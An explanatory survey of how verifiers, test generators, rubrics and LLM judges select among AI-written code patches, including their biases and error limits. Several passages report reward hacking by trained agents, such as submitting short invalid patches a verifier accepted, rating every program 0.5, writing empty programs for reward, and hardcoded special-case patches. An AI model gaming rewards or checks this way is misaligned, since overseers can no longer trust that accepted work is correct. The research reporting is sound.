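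R4P helped less with choosing between patches. Xu and colleagues paired it with Mini-SE, a simple agent that can search and edit code but cannot run it. R4P discarded the patches it judged wrong, then picked one of the rest. With 16 patches per issue, this raised the share of issues solved from 26.2% to 32.8%. On patches from the DeepSWE agent, R4P chose about as well as DeepSWE's own verifier without using any trajectories, while verifiers built for other agents did worse. This supports the argument that a verifier should not depend on one agent's habits.

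### What generated tests miss

R2E-Gym also includes a verifier that runs code. A testing agent explores the project and its existing tests, then writes a script with ten new tests for the issue. Candidates with the best result on the regression tests score one point for each new test they pass, and all others score zero. Choosing among 26 patches this way solved 43.7% of the issues, almost the same as the 42.8% from reading trajectories. A single attempt solved 34.4%, and at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4%.

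The two methods reach similar scores but have different weaknesses. Suppose the faulty perfect-square program is part of a larger project, and a user reports that it returns 36 for the input 36. One patch corrects the comparison, while another only adds a special case that returns 49 for the input 36.

| Generated test | Original code | Correct patch | Special-case patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 should give 9 | pass | pass | pass |
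| 36 should give 49 | fail | pass | pass |
| 49 should give 64 | fail | pass | fail |
| 49 should give 49 | pass | fail | pass |

The first test passes even before the repair, so it doesn't reproduce the bug. The second reproduces the bug, but both patches pass it. Only the correct patch passes the third. The fourth contains the same mistake as the original code. Jain and colleagues call such a test toxic because a wrong patch passes it and a correct one fails. Each patch passes three tests, so counting passes gives a tie, and without the third test the wrong patch would win.

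For most of the issues the researchers examined, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the leading correct patches from the leading wrong ones. Many of the others either passed on the unrepaired code or failed even on the correct solution, usually because of errors in the tests. Toxic tests were rare, but for a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests.

A verifier that reads trajectories rarely produces ties, because its score can take any value between 0 and 1. Jain and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their hybrid keeps the candidates with the highest reading scores and ranks them by

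hybrid score = number of tests passed + reading score

The reading score is at most 1, so it mostly breaks ties between candidates that pass the same number of tests. The hybrid solved 51.0% of the issues, over seven points more than either method alone, and achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

Each part of the hybrid contributed to the result. Adding only regression tests to the reading score gave 47.4%. Replacing the testing agent's tests with those from Agentless, which writes tests without exploring the project, gave 48.8%. Ranking all the candidates instead of only those with high reading scores gave 49.8%, probably because toxic tests could then promote poor patches. Extra tests also helped more than extra patches. With 16 patches per issue, the score was 47.6%. Five more patches raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3%.

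### Predicting a test report

If good tests exist but the project is hard to run, a model can try to predict the test results. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on real test runs to do this. The model reads a patch and the tests, reasons through what would happen, and writes a simulated test report followed by a verdict of 1 or 0. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-World to choose among eight patches per issue. It ran the prediction three times for each patch and picked the patch with the highest average verdict, breaking ties at random. This raised the share of issues solved from 61.4% to 70.8%. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 76.2% of issues, so the increase was nearly two thirds of the possible gain.

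The result isn't a Best@8 score, however, because SWE-World's input includes the benchmark's hidden tests. According to the paper's appendix, the input also includes the background information given to a companion model, and that information contains the human fix. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, SWE-World raised another agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%, while the verifiers from R2E-Gym and OpenHands, a widely used agent framework, raised it to only 59.4% and 59.6%. Those verifiers normally judge without the hidden tests or the fix, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting a report is the better method. The fix isn't available for a new issue, and the tests often aren't either.

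Even with this information, the larger of two SWE-World models predicted the outcome correctly for only 77.0% of patches. GLM-4.7, a general model without that special training, was correct for 76.8%. Following a test through thousands of lines of code is evidently difficult even when the model is told what the test checks.

### Does a good selector make a good teacher?

Verifier scores can also replace test results as the reward when training an agent with reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues found that a verifier can be good at choosing patches and still work poorly as a reward. Two early versions of their verifier SWE-RM, A and B, improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among its attempts. When used as the reward, A gave smooth training, but with B training became unstable and collapsed.

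Suppose, for example, that an agent makes four attempts at an issue, and a verifier scores the two correct ones 0.9 and 0.2 and the two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.6. If the verifier is only used to choose the best attempt, it picks the one with 0.9, which is correct. But reinforcement learning that compares each score with the average of 0.6 will make the correct attempt with 0.2 less likely and the wrong attempt with 0.7 more likely.

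Shum and colleagues therefore propose two more measures, AUC and calibration error. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. In the example it is 0.5, no better than chance, although the choice was right. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates. If trajectories with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.3. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Because A was better on both measures, the comparison cannot show which matters more for training.

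A high AUC doesn't guarantee good choices either. SWE-Gym's verifier and SWE-RM had similar AUCs on trajectories by Qwen3-Coder-Flash (0.776 and 0.783), yet SWE-RM raised the agent's score by more than 10 points and SWE-Gym's verifier gave no improvement. One likely reason is that AUC pools the trajectories from all issues. A verifier can get a high AUC by recognising which issues are easy, but that doesn't help it choose between patches for the same issue.

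In the main training experiment, SWE-RM's score s was added to the reward from real tests. The reward was 1 + s for a patch that passed, s for one that failed and s − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. This meant that a failed attempt couldn't get a higher reward than a successful one, but the agent still got some guidance when all its attempts failed. After this training, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, compared with 51.8% after training on test results alone. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 32.5% with the combined reward, 30.0% with tests alone and 31.3% with SWE-RM alone. It scored only 15.0% with a poorly calibrated verifier that chose patches about as well as SWE-RM.

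Written reasoning may help prevent such failures. When Sun and colleagues rewarded an agent with a version of SWE-World that skipped the reasoning, the agent soon learned to submit short, invalid patches that SWE-World accepted. Training with the reasoning version remained stable. In a separate test with a smaller training set, reasoning raised the accuracy of SWE-World's verdicts from 57.8% to 71.2%. R4P, which also reasons before it answers, was the only source of reward for the agent Mini-SE. Training with R4P's rewards raised Mini-SE's score by 10 points over about 300 steps without a collapse, although more than a quarter of R4P's verdicts on the evaluation patches were wrong.

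### A checklist for each issue

An agent can also study the project and write down what a good patch should do. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested this idea at the company Scale AI. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading, and their method has four steps:

1. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the issue and explores the project for up to 30 turns, searching for relevant code and opening files. It cannot access the hidden tests, the human fix or the project's history.
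2. The agent writes criteria in four groups. File change (4 to 8 criteria) covers whether the edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary. Specification alignment (3 to 6) covers what the issue asks for. Integrity (3 to 6) rules out cheating and careless changes, such as weakening existing tests. Runtime (3 to 6) covers whether the code should behave properly when it runs. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential).
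3. GPT-5 reads the issue, the rubric and one patch, and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). It doesn't run the patch or read the trajectory.
4. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and the patch with the highest score wins.

With wᵢ as the weight of criterion i and sᵢ as its mark, the score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A short rubric for the perfect-square issue might have one criterion from each group: the patch edits only the faulty function (weight 1), every perfect square leads to the next one (3), existing tests stay unchanged (2), and the loop always ends (3). The correct patch meets all four and scores 1. The patch with the special case fails only the second and scores 6/9, or 0.67. The rubric can therefore expose the shortcut even if nobody tests the input 49.

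Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics with other ways of choosing among 16 patches per issue. In the patch classifier, GPT-5 directly rates how likely a patch is to be correct. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* develops this approach further. Self-consistency picks the patch whose text is most like the others. For patch similarity, Claude writes its own patch and GPT-5 rates how similar each candidate is to it. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

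| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Self-consistency | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Generated tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Patch similarity | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Patch classifier | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| At least one of 16 correct | 51.4 | 65.6 |

For Qwen3-32B, rubrics achieved 62% of the possible gain. They beat the patch classifier by 3.5 points, or about 18 of the 500 issues. This lead depended on Claude exploring the project. When Claude wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, the score fell by 4.0 points, to slightly below that of the patch classifier. Without access to the code, Claude tended to write vague criteria, for example requiring changes to the file that contains certain logic instead of naming the class and the file. For Qwen3-Coder, writing the rubrics from the issue alone lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

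Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches with it cost $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for generated tests. However, both models used for the rubrics are much stronger than the ones that wrote the patches, and a user with access to Claude could ask it for a patch instead. Most of the benefit disappeared when weaker models wrote the rubrics. Qwen3-Coder's own rubrics raised its score from 39.6% to only about 45%. Training may narrow this difference, since Qwen3-32B chose patches better after learning to write rubrics from 2,000 of Claude's examples than after learning to classify patches.

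The benchmark's contamination may also have helped, because Claude could have written some criteria with a memorised human fix in mind.

Some patches pass the hidden tests but score poorly on the rubric. In one Matplotlib issue, the program crashed when saving certain figures because part of it received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a box of size zero whenever the renderer was missing. This avoided the crash and passed every test, but it didn't supply the missing renderer.

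To find out how often such objections are justified, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 audit rubric judgements on 100 issues, using the hidden tests and the human fix as a reference. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It rated the other 46% as not useful, for reasons such as demanding one particular solution, repeating another criterion or conflicting with the issue. These figures are only a rough guide, because no human checked the ratings and GPT-5 had also graded the patches.

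The human fixes provide a more independent check. They all pass the hidden tests but averaged only 0.82 on Claude's rubrics, losing points mainly on criteria about where to make the change. A rubric can therefore penalise a correct patch for changing an unexpected place, much as a toxic test rejects correct behaviour. But rubrics and tests don't always make the same mistakes, and a simple combination of the two worked better for choosing patches than either alone.

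## Using a general language model as the judge

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess one or more candidate solutions to a task. Claude studied the project and wrote a rubric before GPT-5 graded patches against it, but an LLM judge works without this preparation. Nobody has to train a verifier, set up the project or write tests, and users can switch to a better judge as soon as one comes out. However, the verdict can depend on prompt details unrelated to the code.

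### Scores and comparisons

In absolute scoring, the judge rates each candidate separately, for example from 1 to 10. This takes only one call per candidate, but the judge must apply the scale consistently across calls, so that an 8 means the same for every program.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two candidates and decides which is better, so it doesn't need a stable scoring scale. However, 16 candidates form 120 pairs, and the verdicts can conflict. For example, A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A.

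*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how absolute scores fail. Qwen3-4B-Instruct judged 16 of its own programs, four of them correct, for a LiveCodeBench problem about matching elements to groups by divisibility. With absolute scoring, the model gave 12 of the 16 programs 10 out of 10, and the one selected was too slow for large inputs because it checked every group against every element. With pairwise comparison, the same model chose a correct program that looked up each group's divisors.

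### The probabilities behind a score

Whole-number scores can also produce ties when the judge rates two candidates in the same prompt. In the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* experiments, about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench were ties. A language model computes a probability for every possible score, but an ordinary judge outputs a single score and discards the probabilities.

Suppose a judge rates the two perfect-square programs from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

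| Score | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% |
| Most probable score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected score | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The most probable score is 5 for both programs, so an ordinary judge would report a tie. The expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, is higher for the correct program.

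*LLM-as-a-Verifier* builds on this idea in four steps:

1. The judge receives the task, two trajectories and one criterion, and rates both trajectories on a scale with 20 levels. Letters stand for the levels, so that each level is a single token.
2. The software reads the probabilities of these tokens and computes the expected score of each trajectory.
3. It repeats this several times for each of three criteria: whether the trajectory meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors. It then averages the results.
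4. It rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1 and converts them into a preference.

With C criteria and K repetitions, the score of a trajectory before rescaling is

R = (1 / CK) Σ p(v) · φ(v)

where the sum covers every criterion, repetition and score token v, and φ(v) is the number that the token stands for. After rescaling, the preference for A over B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

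In the example, the rescaled scores are 0.875 and 0.725, which gives the correct program a preference of 54%. No preference can exceed 73%, because the scores differ by at most 1. A single comparison therefore has limited influence on the final ranking.

The researchers tested how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful Terminal-Bench trajectory higher than a failed one. This pairwise accuracy rose from 73.1% at the coarsest setting to 77.5% with 20 score tokens. Increasing repetitions from 1 to 16 raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. The gains overlap, since every experiment ended at about 78%. Of the three improvements, only finer scores need no extra calls. By default, the method uses eight repetitions and three criteria, or 24 judgements per pair.

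A judge can still make mistakes when ties are removed. In one task, agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. The other agent gave up waiting and ran its check on a modified copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Gemini's written reasoning identified the flawed check but often described it as minor. The table shows the results of 100 runs.

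| Scoring | Correct one higher | Tie | Wrong one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the finer scores helped. But users can see from a tie that the judge could not separate the candidates, and expected scores rarely tie.

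Some companies don't reveal token probabilities for their best models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis, which Gemini 2.5 Flash read before scoring the trajectories. With one judgement per pair, this method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. With 16 judgements per pair, the lead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.1.

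### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing every pair wastes many calls to the judge on candidates that are clearly bad. Singh and colleagues use a Swiss-system tournament, a format from chess in which players meet opponents with similar results. The judge first compares each candidate with a minimum number of others. The software then sorts the candidates by their results so far and pairs neighbours that the judge has not yet compared, because the outcome is least certain between candidates with similar results.

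In each comparison, the judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10. A candidate's overall score is a weighted share of its wins:

μᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight w is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count. If a candidate wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, and its score is 0.86, whereas counting wins would give 0.5.

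Choosing among 16 programs per CodeContests problem, GPT-OSS-20B solved 66.1% of problems with absolute scores and 73.3% with the tournament. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 39.4% and 46.1%. The tournament used up to three comparisons per candidate, but it still did better when both methods had 64 calls for generating and judging. Under that limit, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the coding benchmarks with absolute scores and 45% with comparisons. The limit somewhat favours the tournament, because each comparison prompt contains two programs.

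Comparing solutions in pairs matters more than how the pairs are chosen. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% with the tournament and 72.5% with randomly chosen pairs, a difference of five problems. Most of the gain over a single attempt came on hard problems, where accuracy rose from 40.2% to 63.9%. A single attempt already solved 99.3% of the easy problems.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* saves comparisons by concentrating on a few leaders, called pivots:

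1. The software arranges the candidates in a random circle, and the judge compares each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in first place in the prompt and once in second.
2. The candidates with the highest average preference become the pivots.
3. The judge compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with each other.
4. The candidate with the highest average preference over all its comparisons wins.

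With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes at most 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons instead of 190. The researchers tested both tournaments on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with 20 trajectories each.

| Method | Comparisons in total | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 52.6 |
| V1 | 1,400 | 64.6 |
| V1 | 4,200 | 65.6 |
| V1 | 9,800 | 65.5 |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2 |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1 |
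| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4 |

The first 1,400 comparisons added 12 points, and nearly 12,000 more added less than three. At about 4,500 comparisons, the two tournaments differed by the equivalent of about half a task.

Results for patches are less consistent. On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches per issue and judge them using only the issue and the edits. The first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, compared with 28.3% when patches were chosen by absolute scores and 33.3% when they were chosen by V1's tournament. In the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* experiments on the same benchmark, a single attempt solved 23.5%, compared with 29.7% for absolute scores, 31.0% for V1's tournament and 33.0% for the newer method. V1's tournament thus beat absolute scores by 5 percentage points in the first study and 1.3 in the second.

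On SWE-bench Verified, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* chose among three patches per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. It solved 78.2% of the issues, while the three models averaged 76.1%. At least one of the three patches was correct for 84.4% of the issues, so the judge achieved a quarter of the possible gain over that average. A single attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, solved 76.8%, so adding two models and a judge solved only seven more of the 500 issues.

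A judge can also choose between actions while an agent is still working. With Gemini 3 Flash on Terminal-Bench, choosing among nine possible actions at each step raised the success rate from 49.8% to 54.3%.

### Training one model to write and compare

The judges described so far were not trained for the task. Singh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them. For each training problem, the model wrote four programs, which were run on tests, and then made four comparisons between them. Training on comparisons between the model's latest programs worked better on all three benchmarks than training on comparisons between programs collected in advance.

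A program received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests. When the model compared two programs, its ratings were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each rating v was then scored against the truth y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The score was 1 − |v − y| if v was within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the comparison was the average of the two scores. For example, rating a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 gave a reward of 0.9, while rating both 0.5 gave 0.

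Training collapsed in two ways. Without the limit of 0.2, the model learned to rate every program 0.5, which was never very wrong but gave no information. When both programs in a pair could be wrong, the model could earn a high reward by writing empty programs and correctly rating them as wrong, so the researchers used only pairs with at least one correct program.

With two comparisons per candidate, the trained model solved 53.9% of one LiveCodeBench set, while a model trained the same way to give absolute scores solved 47.4%. Part of this gain comes from the tournament. When both used the tournament, a jointly trained model beat one trained only to write code by 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench.

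Learning to compare also made the model better at writing programs. With a single attempt and no judge, it beat the model trained only to write code by 2.7 to 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.7 on CodeContests. The additional task required no extra responses, since both kinds of training used eight per problem.

### Order of presentation

The order of the candidates in a comparison prompt can affect the judge's verdict. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, had 13 judges predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and the researchers compared its overall accuracy with its accuracy on pairs where it gave the same verdict both times.

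They report a gap of 8 to 24 points for off-the-shelf models and 10 to 45 points for language models trained as judges. But their results include a gap of 39 points for one off-the-shelf model, Llama-3.1-70B, on code from chats. Reward models had no gap because the order doesn't affect their scores, but most predicted preferences little better than chance.

The order in which a model sees two programs affects its judgments of correctness as well as of developers' preferences. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used pairs in which one program had passed its tests and the other had failed. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the correct program 61.0% of the time when it came first and 44.3% when it came second. Qwen3-4B had the opposite bias, choosing correctly 67.5% of the time when the correct program came first and 75.4% when it came second, although it gave a usable verdict for only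 about half of the pairs. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, no fixed correction would work for all of them.

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change. For Claude Sonnet 4 on code completions, this raised agreement with developers from 55.6% to 68.1%, but it doubled the number of calls and left some pairs without a verdict. On code edits, even the language models' consistent verdicts agreed with developers only 51% to 56% of the time, so order was not the main problem there. The circle in the pivot tournament is a remedy that needs fewer calls, since it puts every candidate in each position once without repeating a pair.

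### Notes that leave the code unchanged

Zhao and colleagues also added short notes about the two candidates without changing the code. In one version, a note described the first candidate's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the correct program.

| Note about the first candidate | Correct program first (%) | Correct program second (%) |
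|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 |
| Long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 |
| From the judge's own model family | 63.5 | 46.2 |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first program more than nine times out of ten, whether or not it was correct. Such notes also affect larger models. A GPT model chose the correct program 80.0% of the time without notes, 89.2% when a note called it a refined revision and 70.0% when a note called it long and detailed.

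Repeating the judgement does not expose this bias. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice for 58.6% of the pairs without notes and for 86.1% with the note about tone, so the note made its verdicts more consistent but less informative. Reading token probabilities does not help either. In one hard example with the correct program first, the note raised the probability of choosing that program from 1% to 71%. A note on the wrong program would presumably raise that program's expected score in the same way.

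Zhao and colleagues recommend neutral prompts and judging the programs in both orders, but they did not measure how much these remedies help. Swapping the order would not correct for a misleading comment, because the comment moves with the program. Removing comments and the agent's own claims before judging seems more direct, though claims about real test runs can be useful evidence.

### A preference for its own style

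A model may favour answers that resemble its own. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. They used only pairs whose scores from two other models differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that did not include that judge's answers.

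Across 20 models, the more capable ones were not reliably less biased towards their own answers, and some of the strongest clearly favoured them. Having the judge compare the answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The questions were general, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the size of the effect may differ for code.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, labelling a program as coming from the judge's own model family changed accuracy by only about two points. This doesn't rule out a preference for code written in a familiar style. If one model wrote all the candidates, such a preference gives none of them an obvious advantage, although the judge may still approve too many wrong ones. The preference matters more when several models contribute, as in the SWE-bench Verified experiment, where the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash and one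 of the three patches came from Gemini 3 Flash.

### Rejecting correct code

Judges can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 small tasks and tested whether five models could judge if each program met its description. One prompt required only a yes or no, while another also required an explanation and a repair for any rejected program. The table shows how often the models rejected correct HumanEval programs.

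| Model | Verdict only (%) | Verdict, explanation and repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 84.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 48.8 |

The longer prompt asked for the verdict first, so writing a long critique did not cause the models to reject the code. The request for a repair may have suggested that something was wrong. Asking for an explanation without a repair had mixed effects, and slightly reduced false rejections by Gemini and Mistral. The stricter verdicts caught a few more faults. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451.

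In 48% of false rejections, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that the task did not contain, and in 13%, an error at a boundary, such as `<` where the program correctly used `<=`. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since task descriptions can be ambiguous.

Even when a model correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation could mislead whoever had to repair it. On HumanEval, GPT-4o described the symptom correctly in 98.2% of these cases but identified the type of fault in only 59.1%. This matters for self-collaboration because the coder acts on the tester's report.

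An overly strict judge does less harm when it only ranks candidates than when a system uses its verdict to decide whether to accept a program or send it back for changes. If the strictness lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Jin and Chen tried to correct false rejections by running the judge's proposed repair. If the original program passes the tests and the repair either behaves identically or fails, their filter changes the verdict to acceptance. If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands. Averaged over the five models, this cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though false acceptances rose slightly in most cases. But the filter used the benchmarks' own tests as well as tests written by GPT-4o. A user with such reliable tests could run them on the original program and would hardly need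 the judge.

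## What happens when an imperfect verifier makes the choice

Even if a verifier makes few mistakes, most of the programs it accepts can be wrong when the generator seldom succeeds. Wrong programs are then so common that the small share the verifier accepts can outnumber the correct programs it accepts.

### The chance that an accepted program is correct

Suppose a generator writes a correct program with probability p, and a verifier accepts a correct program with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. By Bayes' rule,

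P(correct | accepted) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

A hypothetical verifier accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator succeeds 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 200 correct programs and 800 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 180 of the correct programs and 80 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted programs are correct. If the generator succeeds only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 correct programs and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted programs are correct.

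Sampling until the verifier accepts something cannot raise this figure, because each new attempt has the same odds of 18 to 98. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of submitting a correct program after up to N attempts:

(tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. More attempts bring it closer to 1, but they leave the first factor unchanged. For the task with a 2% success rate, the formula gives these results:

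| Attempts | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Submits nothing | At least one correct program among the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.8% | 88.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 59.9% | 29.1% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

False positives matter far more here than false rejections. A false rejection only leads to more attempts, so a verifier that accepted every correct program would raise the limit from 16% to only 17%. Accepting 1% of wrong programs instead of 10% would raise the limit to 65%.

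### Resampling with weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. Each model generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For some models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models cannot match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, however many attempts they make. The effect came mainly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the programs that passed were wrong.

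In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, which would turn 2.5 into 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

The term "false-positive rate" has two meanings in this research, and they give opposite trends as models get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On HumanEval, that share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Both trends can hold at these rates. For example, if the weak model succeeds 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept all correct programs, then 12% of the weak model's accepted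 programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

### How many attempts are worth making

Submitting a wrong program can be worse than submitting nothing, so Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with no penalty for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try. But with low penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, and the researchers could not explain why.

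A limit on attempts may seem odd, since on any one task a late acceptance is as reliable as an early one. But tasks differ in difficulty, and each rejection makes it more likely that the current task is a hard one. The researchers built a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while it solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following chances:

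| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that a program accepted now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |

If a wrong program does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of correctness is above c / (1 + c). For c = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the user should stop after two attempts. For c = 4 it is 80%, which allows one attempt, and for c = 10 it is 91%, which allows none.

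Stroebl and colleagues also asked models to follow style rules about variable names, line length and comments. For every model and every rule, wrong programs that passed the original tests followed the rule less often than correct programs did. Poor style might therefore be a weak warning sign, though the researchers did not test this.

The formula holds for any verifier with fixed error rates that accepts or rejects independent attempts at a task. The measured limits apply more narrowly because they come from 2024 models and human-written tests, and the researchers excluded tasks where the original tests rejected programs that passed the extended ones. Users who rely on generated tests also face false rejections.

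### Ways to raise the limit

Better tests lower f directly, but they are hard to write. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches that a benchmark had accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the human fix. A language model also judged whether each test would block its wrong patch. Running the tests conclusively checked 61 of its favourable verdicts and confirmed only 31 of them.

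Another option is to accept a program only if two verifiers both accept it. If each has the error rates from the first example and their mistakes are independent, 81% of correct programs pass and only 1% of wrong ones. On the task with a 2% success rate, this raises the chance that an accepted program is correct from 16% to 62%. If the two verifiers always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 16%.

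Real verifiers lie somewhere in between. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight LLM judges on mathematics problems from MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts rather than one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and the final choices hardly improved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. For code, R2E-Gym's hybrid verifier benefited in the same way from combining tests with a reading of the trajectory.

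Ranking can also help, because only the top candidate has to be correct. A verifier that gives many wrong programs moderately high scores can still pick a correct one if correct programs score higher. In Iyengar's comparison, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500, while accepting answers based on judges' verdicts solved about 81%. On GPQA, the same ranking method solved only about 43%, less than using a single judge's verdict.

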